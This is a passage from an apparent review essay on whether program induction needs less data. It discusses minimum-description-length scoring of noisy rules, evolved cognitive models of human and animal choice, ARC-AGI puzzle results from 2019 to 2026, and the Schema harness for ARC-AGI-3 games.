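The true rule needs 0.8 fewer bits than the wrong one, which makes it only 1.8 times as probable. If a second output were faulty and the wrong rule happened to match it too, the true rule would need 22.9 bits, more than the wrong one. Two or more of the ten outputs will be faulty 26% of the time. If a language has 1,000 rules of 19 bits whose outputs look like coin tosses, about one of them will match any given set of ten outputs by luck.

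Ten examples are too few to justify either rule, since writing down the ten outputs with no rule takes only ten bits. The true rule reduces the average from 1 bit per output to 0.47, so it takes about 28 outputs to offset the 15 bits needed to write the rule itself. Without noise it would take 15 outputs, and with 30% noise about 126. Fewer examples are needed when the outputs are lists or pieces of text. A wrong program hardly ever produces a long list correctly by luck, so nine correct lists out of ten are still very strong evidence.

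### Logic rules from mislabelled examples

*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes how a rule learner that has to cover every positive example also fits the mislabelled ones. If someone labels a pair of siblings as grandparent and grandchild, the learner adds a rule just to cover that pair. The paper's remedy is to minimise description length, so that the learner keeps a rule only if the rule shortens the description of the examples by more than its own length.

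*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple score of this kind from an earlier system, MaxSynth. The score is the number of literals in the program (the conditions and conclusions of its rules) plus the number of examples the program gets wrong. Adding a two-literal rule to fit one mislabelled example would raise the score by two and lower it by only one, so MaxSynth leaves the rule out.

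How much noise such a score can tolerate depends on the amount of data. Suppose the true program has six literals and half the examples are positive. One alternative is the empty program, which has no literals but misclassifies every positive example.

| Examples | Cost of the empty program | Cost of the true program with 10% noise | The empty program wins if noise exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | It always wins |
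| 20 | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 16 | 44% |

These are upper limits, because some other wrong program might win at a lower noise level.

Sharma and colleagues replace this count with an exact cost in bits. In their example, the learner knows which numbers from 0 to 9 are prime, even or odd. It sees that 2 and 5 are positive examples and 3 is a negative one. The rule "positive if prime" gets one of the three wrong, and its total cost is 17.5 bits:

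- 2 bits name the relation "prime". Relations with more facts in the background knowledge cost less, which gives more general rules a higher prior.
- 6.5 bits state how reliable the rule is when it says yes and when it says no.
- 3.6 bits state how many of the examples the rule covers.
- 2 bits say which three of the four primes are the examples.
- 3.4 bits give the labels, including the error.

More than half the total describes how the rule performs, which is a lot of overhead for three examples. The fourth item lets the system learn without negative examples because it penalises rules that are too general. If a rule covered all ten numbers, it would take 6.9 bits to specify which three were the examples.

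In tests that included game playing and drug design, the new score handled noise about as well as the old one. It did better when examples were few or unbalanced, and it worked with positive examples alone. The new score therefore reduces the data needed, but the tests compared two ways of scoring programs, so they do not show that programs need less data than other models. The exact score is also difficult to optimise. To compare the two scores exactly, Sharma and colleagues generated many random programs and picked the best by each score. They wrote a separate learner that searches with an approximate score.

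### Equations from noisy measurements

DreamCoder recovered physical laws from data that fit them exactly. Case and Danger (2026) report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their program AlexNot-ODE uses sparse, noisy measurements over time to rediscover known differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business. It extends AlexNot, a system that uses no neural networks. AlexNot searches for the programs that compress the data best, using an evolutionary search guided by built-in pattern-matchers, and returns a range of good candidates along with the best one.

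A differential equation describes how fast something changes. For cooling coffee, the rate of change is proportional to the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's. Nobody measures that rate directly, and estimating it from neighbouring readings magnifies the noise. If two readings are 0.1 seconds apart and each has a typical error of 0.05, the estimated rate has a typical error of 0.7. A true rate of 1 could easily look like 0.3 or 1.7. A learner can avoid this magnified noise by running each candidate equation forward in time and comparing the resulting curve with the readings.

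The errors can then be converted to bits. If they follow a bell curve, a reading that is *d* standard deviations from the prediction takes 0.72*d*² more bits to encode than one exactly on it. An extra term that takes 12 bits to write is therefore worth adding if it corrects one miss of just over four standard deviations, or 17 misses of one standard deviation each. With a dozen readings, including a small but real effect such as air resistance may not save enough bits to justify the extra term, and several equations may be nearly tied, so it is useful for a system to return more than one.

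Of the cases with noisy data, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that learning programs requires less data. An equation with only two or three constants can't fit much of the noise. But, as with DreamCoder's physical laws, the equation was already known, and rediscovering it is an easier test than finding a new one. A harder test would use a system whose equation nobody knows and check the predictions against later measurements.

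### Programs that predict choices

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), the programs predict what people, rats and fruit flies will choose. The subjects repeatedly pick one of several options whose rewards change over time. In the human version, a person presses one of four keys 150 times in a row and receives between 1 and 100 points each time. The aim is to predict which key the person will press next, not to find the best one.

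Psychologists usually model such choices with a rule that gradually adjusts the expected reward *Q* of the chosen option after each reward *r*:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

If a person expects 50 points, receives 70 and has a learning rate α of 0.3, the new expectation is 56. The model then assigns higher choice probabilities to options with higher expectations.

Castro and colleagues searched for better models with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites Python programs and the highest-scoring ones become the starting point for further changes. The language model writes the structure of each program, and a separate procedure fits constants such as the learning rate to each subject. For every species, the best programs predicted choices better than the leading hand-made model.

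The datasets are very large for program induction. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, or about 717 each, for *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. The 20 rats made nearly 1.1 million choices, about 54,000 each. There were 347 flies, according to a summary of the research on the website Deep Paper.

Eckstein and colleagues also found that their best hand-made model correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, while a recurrent neural network (one with a memory of earlier steps) predicted 68.3%. Guessing would give 25%. When they replaced the hand-made model's equations with small neural networks but kept its overall structure, accuracy rose only to 60.8%. So the model fell short because its memory of the past was too limited, not because of the exact form of its equations.

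Accounts differ on whether the first evolved programs matched neural networks. The thread that announced them, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), describes them as on par with the networks. But Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, write that earlier attempts had not done so. Their system, DataDIVER, uses a stronger evolutionary search called AlphaEvolve. They added data from monkeys and a second rat experiment. They developed the programs on half the subjects and tested them on the other half.

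The table compares DataDIVER's best-fitting programs with the hand-made models and recurrent networks. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to the subjects' actual choices, and the differences are in percentage points.

| Subjects and choice | Compared with the hand-made model | Compared with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | +0.50 | No significant difference |
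| Flies, two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

The programs and networks performed about equally on average across the five datasets. The gains over the hand-made models were small but consistent, except on the human data and perhaps the two-step task.

### Shorter programs that people can read

The best-fitting programs were very hard to read. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity using Halstead effort, which multiplies the number of bits needed to write the program's symbols by a rating of how difficult the code is. By this measure, the best-fitting programs were nearly 13 times as complex as the hand-made models.

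Scoring programs by the total number of bits needed to encode the program and its errors would not have fixed this, because the errors make up most of the total when there is so much data. If a hand-made model scores 60%, improving on it by half a percentage point saves about 0.012 bits per choice. Over a million choices, that saves 12,000 bits, enough to offset 1,500 extra characters of code. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs and required each one to reach a minimum score.

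| Program | Part of the gain over the hand-made model it had to keep | Complexity, relative to the best-fitting program | How readable Kasenberg and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | – | 100% | Overwhelmingly long and repetitive |
| High minimum | 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| Medium minimum | 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| Low minimum | 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

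The simplest programs were less complex than the hand-made models, with 59% of their Halstead effort. Of the 58 evolved programs, 54 predicted choices significantly better than the hand-made models did. So experts had missed shorter and more accurate models despite years of work. The search was large, with up to 12 runs of 100,000 steps for each dataset. It also drew on the language model's knowledge of psychology, since the prompts sometimes included suggestions to try ideas from the literature.

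Reading the programs led to two predictions about people. The first was that an older reward should encourage switching to another key. In the evolved program, the latest reward replaces the value of the chosen key, while the values of the other keys drift towards the recent average. Suppose someone expects 50 points from a key and receives 90, then 50. The usual rule changes the value gradually, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the key ends up at 60, and the 90 still makes the person more likely to press it again. In the evolved program the key is worth 50, and the 90 affects only the average, which raises the values of the other keys. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found that the latest reward encouraged people to stay with a key, while rewards from two to ten choices earlier encouraged them to switch.

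The second prediction is about habits. In two of the programs, the tendency to repeat a key falls to zero as soon as the person presses a different one. Standard models predict that the longer people's run on a key, the more likely they are to return to it. But in the data, the chance of returning rose with the length of the run up to about five presses, then began to fall.

This is good evidence of readability, because the readers worked out what a program implied and then found it. It is not an independent test of the theory, because the patterns come from the same dataset the search used, so a well-fitting program ought to reproduce them. The readers were also experts examining their own system's output, and even they first thought that the program adjusted the value of the chosen key gradually. They needed an automatic procedure, which removed or changed parts of the code one at a time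 and measured the effect, to see that the program could simply replace the value.

In the monkey experiment, an unfamiliar image sometimes replaced one of the three options. Hand-made models usually treat novelty as a bonus added to the expected reward, so a new image's appeal fades at the same rate as any other expectation. Eight of the nine simplified programs kept novelty separate from expected reward, which better matched the monkeys' strong initial preference for new images. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest looking for separate brain signals for the two, but caution that even a program that predicts well may not describe the brain's mechanism.

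*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* used the same kind of search to compare people with language models. Both played rock-paper-scissors against opponents with exploitable habits, and AlphaEvolve wrote programs to model each player's decisions. Judging by these programs, the leading language models can play more strategically than people.

Formulas learned from one experiment can also apply to another. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* uses a task in which people sampled dots to derive short formulas for how they value gathering more information. The formulas predicted the choices of 89 people in a two-option reward task better than a standard formula that gives a bonus to options people have seldom tried. The researchers only had to replace the number of dots sampled with the number of times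 a person had chosen an option.

### Whether the programs need less data

If a program predicts each choice half a percentage point better than the hand-made model but is 500 bits longer, it needs about 42,000 choices to make up for its extra length. A single rat provides that many, but ten choices would save only about a tenth of a bit. Small regularities in noisy behaviour take a lot of data to detect, whatever form the model takes.

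The monkey results suggest that learning programs may need less data than training a neural network. That dataset was smaller, and the evolved programs did better than the hand-made model, while the network did worse. However, the search developed each program's structure using half of the monkeys and then fitted only its constants to each new monkey, whereas the researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each monkey. Some of the programs' advantage may therefore come from combining data across animals, which could also be done with a network. In the human experiment, where the network learned from many people at once, it beat the programs, and Eckstein and colleagues found that its lead over the hand-made model grew with more data.

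Small neural networks are also serious rivals to learned programs. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks with only one to four units often outperform classical models of decision-making. Networks that small can also be interpreted, so programs are not the only interpretable option.

Once a program's structure is known, fitting it to a new subject may take far fewer choices than the original search did, because only a few constants remain to be fitted. A direct test would train a network on the same subjects used to find the program, give both models a new subject's first 50, 100 and 200 choices, and compare their predictions for the rest.

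## ARC grid puzzles, each with a few examples

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now usually called ARC-AGI) has two to six examples, compared with the about 54,000 choices that a single rat supplied for the programs that predict behaviour. François Chollet introduced the collection in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems that are new to it. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

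Case and Danger, who built AlexNot, explain that these puzzles are hard for AI because each has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules down in advance, and because a few pairs of grids are too little data for ordinary deep learning. The rules draw only on ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and telling same from different. Only the output grid counts towards the score, so systems that write programs compete directly with those that predict the grid without writing one (transduction).

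### A puzzle and a program that solves it

Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, use a puzzle whose rule is to turn every yellow plus sign light blue. Here is a small made-up example of the same rule, with Y for yellow, B for light blue and a dot for an empty cell:

```
Before               After
. Y . . . . .        . B . . . . .
Y Y Y . Y Y .        B B B . Y Y .
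. Y . . . Y .        . B . . . Y .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

This program solves it:

```
solve(grid)  =  make a copy of the grid;
                for every cell that is not on the edge:
                    if the cell and its four neighbours are yellow in the original,
                    colour all five light blue in the copy;
                return the copy
```

The program looks at the original and colours the copy because two pluses can overlap. If it looked at the copy, colouring one plus would hide the other.

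Two other programs fit the same example. One recolours any group of exactly five yellow cells, and the other recolours a plus only if no other yellow cell touches it. A straight line of five yellow cells would distinguish the five-cell program from the other two. A plus with a sixth yellow cell attached would distinguish the program above from both alternatives.

A grid can have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. At that size there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible outputs, so a program almost never produces the correct one by chance. The wrong programs that still fit the examples are similar to the right one and differ from it only in cases the examples don't include.

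### Two editions, and which tasks a score refers to

The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025. According to Case and Danger, its makers removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, measured how hard the puzzles were for people, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, concludes that people can solve all of them without training, though this does not mean that every person can. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts the average person's accuracy at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

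*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the three sets of 120 tasks each that are used to score systems on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone can download the public evaluation tasks, along with 1,000 training tasks, but the semi-private and private tasks are hidden. The competition's "public leaderboard" shows scores on the semi-private tasks, not the public ones, and the private tasks decide the final ranking. A system may give two answers for each test grid. Competition entries run without internet access on four GPUs for at most 12 hours, which leaves about three minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks.

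A difference of a few percentage points between scores on two sets means very little. If a system can solve half of all puzzles of this kind, its score on a random 120 of them has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A language model's training data may also have included the public tasks.

### Search in hand-made languages, 2019 to 2024

Early entrants mostly searched for programs in languages they had designed for grids. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes the years from 2020 to 2022 as dominated by symbolic methods, often a clever exhaustive search with a limit on program length. The limit is hard to avoid because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with length. The grid language of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues has 91 functions, which allows about 4.7 million billion eight-step programs, without counting the choice of what each function applies to.

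Puzzles that combine several rules are therefore especially hard for this approach. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second edition of the benchmark, reports that Icecuber, a search program from 2020, scores 17.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The paper treats scores below 5% as noise.

ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the contest, reported that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. By then the great majority of entrants used neural networks. That year Li, Ellis and others, in *Combining induction and transduction for abstract reasoning*, used artificial puzzles to train models both to write programs and to predict the output grid directly. They found that the two approaches solved different puzzles, and combined them. Neural methods still did poorly on the new edition, ARC-AGI-2. The 2024 winner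 scored 2.5% on its semi-private tasks, compared with 56.0% on those of ARC-AGI-1.

### The 2025 winners

A year later, the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per task. NVIDIA, whose researchers formed the team, attributes the result to a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Case and Danger classify the system as purely neural. Programs still helped the most successful entries of this period, according to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, because entrants used grid languages to generate many artificial puzzles for training. The network thus learned the designer's knowledge of grids from training data instead of being given it as a set of permitted functions.

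The competition also gave awards for papers, and the three main winners got their prior knowledge in very different ways. ARC Prize summarises them as follows:

- **Tiny Recursive Model** came first. It is a network of about 7 million parameters that keeps a current answer and a separate working state, and refines them repeatedly. It writes no program. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.
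- **SOAR** came second. A language model writes programs, an evolutionary search improves them, and the model then trains on the record of that search. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made language or a collection of human solutions.
- **CompressARC** came third. It trains a new network on each puzzle, with no pretraining and no outside data, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. It scored roughly 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

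Of the three, only SOAR searches for programs in the ordinary sense. Like DreamCoder, it learns from its own solutions, but it stores what it learns in the language model's weights rather than in a library. CompressARC applies the usual preference for short descriptions to a neural network, so the advantages of that preference are not necessarily specific to programs. ARC Prize (2025) saw "refinement loops" as the year's common theme, and a system can refine a grid as well as it can refine code.

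### The same model with and without programs

These systems differ in too many ways for us to tell from their scores whether writing a program helps. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using one language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for both methods on the 120 public evaluation tasks.

For direct prediction, the model produced 12 candidate grids for each test input, and a vote determined which two to submit. For program writing, it produced up to 16 programs per task, and the system gave priority to those that reproduced the most examples. A third version took one or two of these programs and improved them by evolution, changing and recombining pieces of code, sometimes with the model's help.

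A task counted as solved only if a method got every test grid right in at least two of three runs. The program columns below pool the plain and evolved versions.

| | Programs solved it | Programs did not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction solved it | 65 tasks | 28 tasks |
| Direct prediction did not | 7 tasks | 20 tasks |

Direct prediction solved 93 tasks, and the best single program-writing method solved 68. Only programs solved the seven tasks in the lower left, which is consistent with the 2024 finding that the two approaches solve different puzzles, but direct prediction solved many more that programs did not. Allowing ordinary Python as well as the 91-function language raised the pooled total for programs from 72 to 81. Even then, only direct prediction solved 21 tasks, and only programs solved nine.

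The system found a program that fitted every example for 106 of the 120 tasks, but on at least 38 of those tasks the submission still failed. Of the 28 tasks that only direct prediction solved, 27 had a program that fitted every example. Programs for ARC puzzles can fit all the examples and still be wrong, like the CodeARC programs that fitted ten examples and were wrong.

Better selection among the sampled programs would close only part of the gap with direct prediction. The 16 sampled programs included a correct one for 71 or 72 tasks, and the system submitted a correct one for 61 to 64. Perfect selection would therefore solve about ten more tasks, still some 20 fewer than direct prediction. For the remaining tasks, none of the sampled programs was correct.

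Singhal and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5, which labelled long strings of bits far better by writing programs than by predicting the labels directly. But those tasks required exact calculation and came with 200 examples, half of which the researchers could set aside to choose between programs. An ARC puzzle has too few examples for that. Its rule may also depend on a visual judgement, such as which cells belong to one object. A model that predicts the grid can make that judgement separately for each input, whereas a program needs a definition of "object" that still works on a new grid. This may explain much of the gap, though the experiment did not test it.

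Newer models have widened the gap. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and eight attempts, direct prediction scored 110.2 out of 120, compared with 73.0 for Python programs and 67.0 for programs in the grid language. These scores follow the competition's rules, which give partial credit when a task has several test grids. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cannot rule out that the models saw the public tasks in training. If they did, remembered answers would probably help direct prediction more than program writing.

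### What a checkable program is good for

Programs also took more attempts. Predicting one grid per test input, an average of 1.39 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash per task, scored 63.8. Sampled programs needed 16 attempts to reach a similar score, 66.3.

The system can test a program on the examples before submitting it. Programs that failed the examples produced the right test grid in at most two cases per run of 120 tasks, so it was safe to discard them. Stopping early, after finding two fitting programs that predicted different test grids, saved 38% of the 16 permitted calls and kept the score at 66.3. Stopping at the first fitting program saved 73% but lowered the score to 56.0, a direct measure of how often the first fitting program is wrong.

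Testing also lets a search improve programs without further use of the model. Evolution raised the score from 41.8 to 51.7 when it started from a single program. When it started from two, the score rose from 49.2 to 58.4, with a median search time of seven seconds per task.

The search needed the language model's programs as a good starting point. Without them, evolution in the same 91-function language found no program that fitted all the examples of even one task, in three runs over all 120 tasks. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a similar combination, developed on a home graphics card with 4 GB of memory and tested on the first 60 public tasks. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, its language model solved two tasks on its own, and genetic search solved four more.

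### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize had set a target of 85% on the private tasks, and on 4 December 2026 it announced that four teams had passed it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%, on the same kind of hardware.

This shows that a system running offline can solve nearly all of these puzzles from their few examples, but not that program induction was responsible. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe systems with or without programs. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require prize-winners to publish their code, so other researchers can check how each winning system produces its grids. It would be useful to rerun each one with program writing switched off.

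One of the year's leading systems, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), writes programs. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Its agents are copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that can write files and run code.

Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each in its own workspace. Each agent proposes a transformation, writes it as a program and tests it. In the puzzle with the yellow plus signs, an agent might start with "recolour every group of five", notice that a straight group of five stays yellow in one of the examples, and rewrite the program to check the shape. A component called the refiner then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate output grids.

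Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that many programs fit the examples but fail on the test grid, and the refiner could help with this. A program that fits three examples may leave half an object uncoloured in the fourth grid, and a model that is shown the result can detect the error even though no example contradicts the program. Lee and colleagues used a second model in much the same way to reject "State: Jersey". But once the refiner has changed a grid, the answer is no longer just the program's output. Frieder's system therefore combines induction and transduction, and its score reflects both.

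Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the hardware. The model has 176 billion parameters, which would take 352 GB at the usual 16 bits each, and the four permitted processors have 96 GB between them. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored the others at three bits per parameter, and trained the reduced model to imitate the original. The full model would take about 66 GB at three bits per parameter. One of the selected submissions also used weights trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward). Frieder concludes that the performance came from many complementary choices rather than any single component, which is a reason not to credit the programs alone.

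### Where the prior comes from

All these systems get the same two to six examples per puzzle, fewer than the "five to ten" in the claim by Ellis and colleagues. But they differ enormously in what they have before the first example.

AlexNot, at one extreme, uses no neural network, and its knowledge of grids consists of pattern-matchers that its designers wrote. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, equivalent to 16 out of 120, using 30 processor-seconds and $0.000035 per task, which is more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues solved none of the same tasks by evolution without a language model. Both searches were symbolic, so the difference must lie in their languages, their guidance and how they score candidates. AlexNot rewards programs for compressing the data, whereas the other search scored them by the share of example outputs they got right,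 which may give evolution too little information to improve a nearly correct program.

Neural networks can also solve some of these puzzles without starting from a pretrained language model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. It was trained on the training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The transformer learns a separate code for each puzzle and shares the rest of the network across all puzzles. It scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

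| System | ARC-AGI-2 score and task set | Prepared beforehand | Search cost | Reading or reuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33%, public evaluation | Hand-made pattern-matchers | 30 processor-seconds per task | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, evolved programs | 57%, public evaluation | Pretraining, 91 grid functions | About 8 model calls per task at the largest budget, plus search | Shared functions compared with plain Python |
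| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct prediction | 77%, public evaluation | Pretraining | 16.7 model calls per task | No program to read |
| Network with 76 million parameters | 35.69%, semi-private | Training from scratch | Up to 12 hours for the hidden tasks | No |
| Frieder's agents | 87.22%, semi-private | Pretrained model with 176 billion parameters | Up to 12 hours for the hidden tasks | A refiner inspects the solutions |
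| NVARC | 24.03%, private | Fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters | About $0.20 per task | No program to read |

AlexNot and the 76-million-parameter network were scored on different tasks. The 22-point gap between them is about four times the standard error from the choice of tasks, so it is unlikely to be luck alone, but one set of tasks could be harder than the other. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which they present as evidence that the combination is better than either part. That is plausible, since AlexNot takes under five minutes for all 240 hidden tasks and leaves NVARC nearly all of the 12 hours. But NVARC's 24.03% is a score on the private tasks, so subtracting it from 31.53% does not give AlexNot's contribution.

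Vakde argues that ARC is a good test of data efficiency because its 1,000 training puzzles contain every concept that the evaluation puzzles need, so a learner could in principle get its whole prior from them. For this test, Vakde would exclude language models, large collections of artificial puzzles, and systems with human knowledge built in. AlexNot fails this standard because its pattern-matchers are human knowledge. A network trained from scratch also fails if it trains on millions of artificial puzzles generated with a grid language that someone designed.

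The results under the stricter conditions do not favour programs. Small networks that write no code got 44% or 45% on ARC-AGI-1, not far below SOAR's 52%, even though SOAR started from a pretrained language model. CompressARC got at least 20% using only the puzzle it was solving and the design of its network. When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues held both the examples and the pretraining constant, direct prediction made better use of them than programs did. AlexNot's strengths are its low cost and the lack of any training run. It is the best example here of programs doing something useful with very little data and computing, but its 13% is far below an average person's score.

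### Reading the solutions and reusing their parts

A correct program for a puzzle contains an explicit statement of the rule, which a correct grid lacks. Case and Danger describe the reasoning of AlexNot, their own system, as entirely readable by people. Most such descriptions come from a system's designers. A useful test would be to show people two programs that both fit the examples and ask which is right, because automatic methods sometimes find the right program but fail the task by choosing another that also fits.

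Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give a more concrete example of what a readable language can help people notice, though it comes from error correction in quantum computers. They rewrote a standard error-correcting procedure in a small, purpose-built language and noticed a damping setting that the usual software package does not expose. In a version of the procedure that needs less computation, damping reduced the error rate from 47.66% to 5.15% and added 4% more work. They were experts translating a known algorithm, so the example shows the value of a transparent language more than the readability of learned programs.

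No two ARC puzzles share a rule, so only parts of a solution can be reused. Many puzzles involve the same steps, such as finding the holes in a shape or picking out the largest object, and the 91 functions in the grid language come from this overlap. A language model listed the main concepts in each of the 1,000 training puzzles, and the researchers, with help from a coding agent, wrote functions for the concepts that occurred in at least three. They did not look at the evaluation tasks while doing so. People and language models therefore chose the functions, whereas DreamCoder would have had to discover them by compressing solutions.

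The language model wrote worse programs with the grid language's functions than in plain Python, scoring 1.7 to 12.2 tasks lower in all 15 comparisons. Evolutionary search improved scores more in the grid language. Starting from two programs, it added 9.2 tasks there and 6.1 in Python, which almost closed the gap. Grand and colleagues saw the same pattern in LILO.

A library can also grow while a system works through the puzzles. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* describes a system by Pang that combines programs evolved by a language model with DreamCoder's idea of a growing library. The system scored 77.1% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Those scores alone do not show how much the library contributed.

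## Video games whose rules are not given

The designer of an ARC grid puzzle picks its examples, but a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to produce them by acting. ARC Prize launched this third edition in March 2026 as a set of small video games. Each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and chooses from at most seven kinds of action, such as moving or clicking. The player gets no explanation of the objects, the rules or the goal. Each action gives a program induction system one example, consisting of the grid before, the action and the grid after.

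The public games have six to ten levels each, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, people can solve all of the games. The score compares the player's actions with those of people playing for the first time. If a game has *L* levels and the agent completes the first *k*, its score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,e_i\right),\qquad e_i=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)^2\right)$$

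where *h* is the number of actions people needed for a level and *a* is the number the agent needed. In a game of six levels, the weights 1 to 6 add up to 21. An agent that matches people on five levels and never finishes the sixth scores 15/21, or 71%. If it finishes the sixth with twice as many actions as people, it gets a quarter of that level's weight and scores 79%.

A score of 100% is higher than an ordinary person reaches. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated from records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. Every experiment uses an action, but thinking between actions does not, so it helps to learn the rules from few examples.

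### Writing a game's rules as code

Kevin Ellis of DreamCoder helped build two earlier systems that use language models to write such rules. WorldCoder (2024) writes Python functions that describe what each action does and what earns a reward, and revises them when they contradict the moves it has recorded. PoE-World (2025) combines many small programs into one probabilistic model, so it can allow for chance. Such systems learn from records of play, but they typically also need to be given a description of the situation, such as which objects there are and where.

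*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that step to the language model as well. Schema is a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The model's weights stay fixed, and everything it learns about a game goes into files.

One of the public games, LS20, illustrates the loop. The player carries a key through a maze and must reach a goal with a key of the right shape and colour before running out of energy. The model first decides what the coloured cells represent, such as walls, the key, or a place to refuel. It then writes a program that predicts the next grid and whether the level ends, given the current grid, an action, and anything worth remembering from earlier turns.

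Schema replays every recorded action through this program and lists the wrong predictions. At one point in LS20, the program got 138 of 139 recorded moves right. Its one error was to predict that the key would stay orange, when the key turned blue. The model added a rule about a tile that changes the key's colour, and the revised program reproduced all 139 moves.

Schema can now plan by running the program instead of the game. It searched for a way to finish the level and found a 15-step route after examining 795 different situations, without taking any real actions. The model can also search for a route to a place where it can test an uncertain rule. When Schema carries out a plan, it compares each result with the program's prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the remaining steps and returns control to the model, which now has one more example to explain.

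### Twelve questions about a string

Zeng and colleagues also used DiG-bench, a set of text games. One of the games shows more clearly how a learner can choose its examples. The player has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. It can check as many strings as its step budget allows, then takes a quiz in which it loses a life for each mistake. On one level, GPT-6 Astra, working in Schema, checked 12 strings.

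| Rule in the program | Strings tried next | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | a: yes | The model guessed that strings must end in a |
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: no | "ba" contradicted the rule |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: yes | "ac" contradicted the rule |
| More a's than b's | baa: yes; abba: no; cad: yes | All three agreed |

The last three strings were well chosen, because "baa" reorders the letters of "aba" without changing their counts, and "abba" adds a second b. The model then answered all eight quiz questions correctly. Each example it learned from gave only a yes or no, which carries little information, yet it needed only a couple more than the "five to ten" in the claim by Ellis and colleagues. But the model already had concepts such as counting letters and comparing totals before the game began.

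Over three runs at medium reasoning effort, Schema won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public DiG-bench games, compared with 8.7 for the same model in a basic harness. At maximum effort the gap was smaller, with Schema averaging 20.3 wins and the basic harness 18.0. A model can therefore get some of Schema's benefit by reasoning for longer.

### Schema's scores, and what happens without the program

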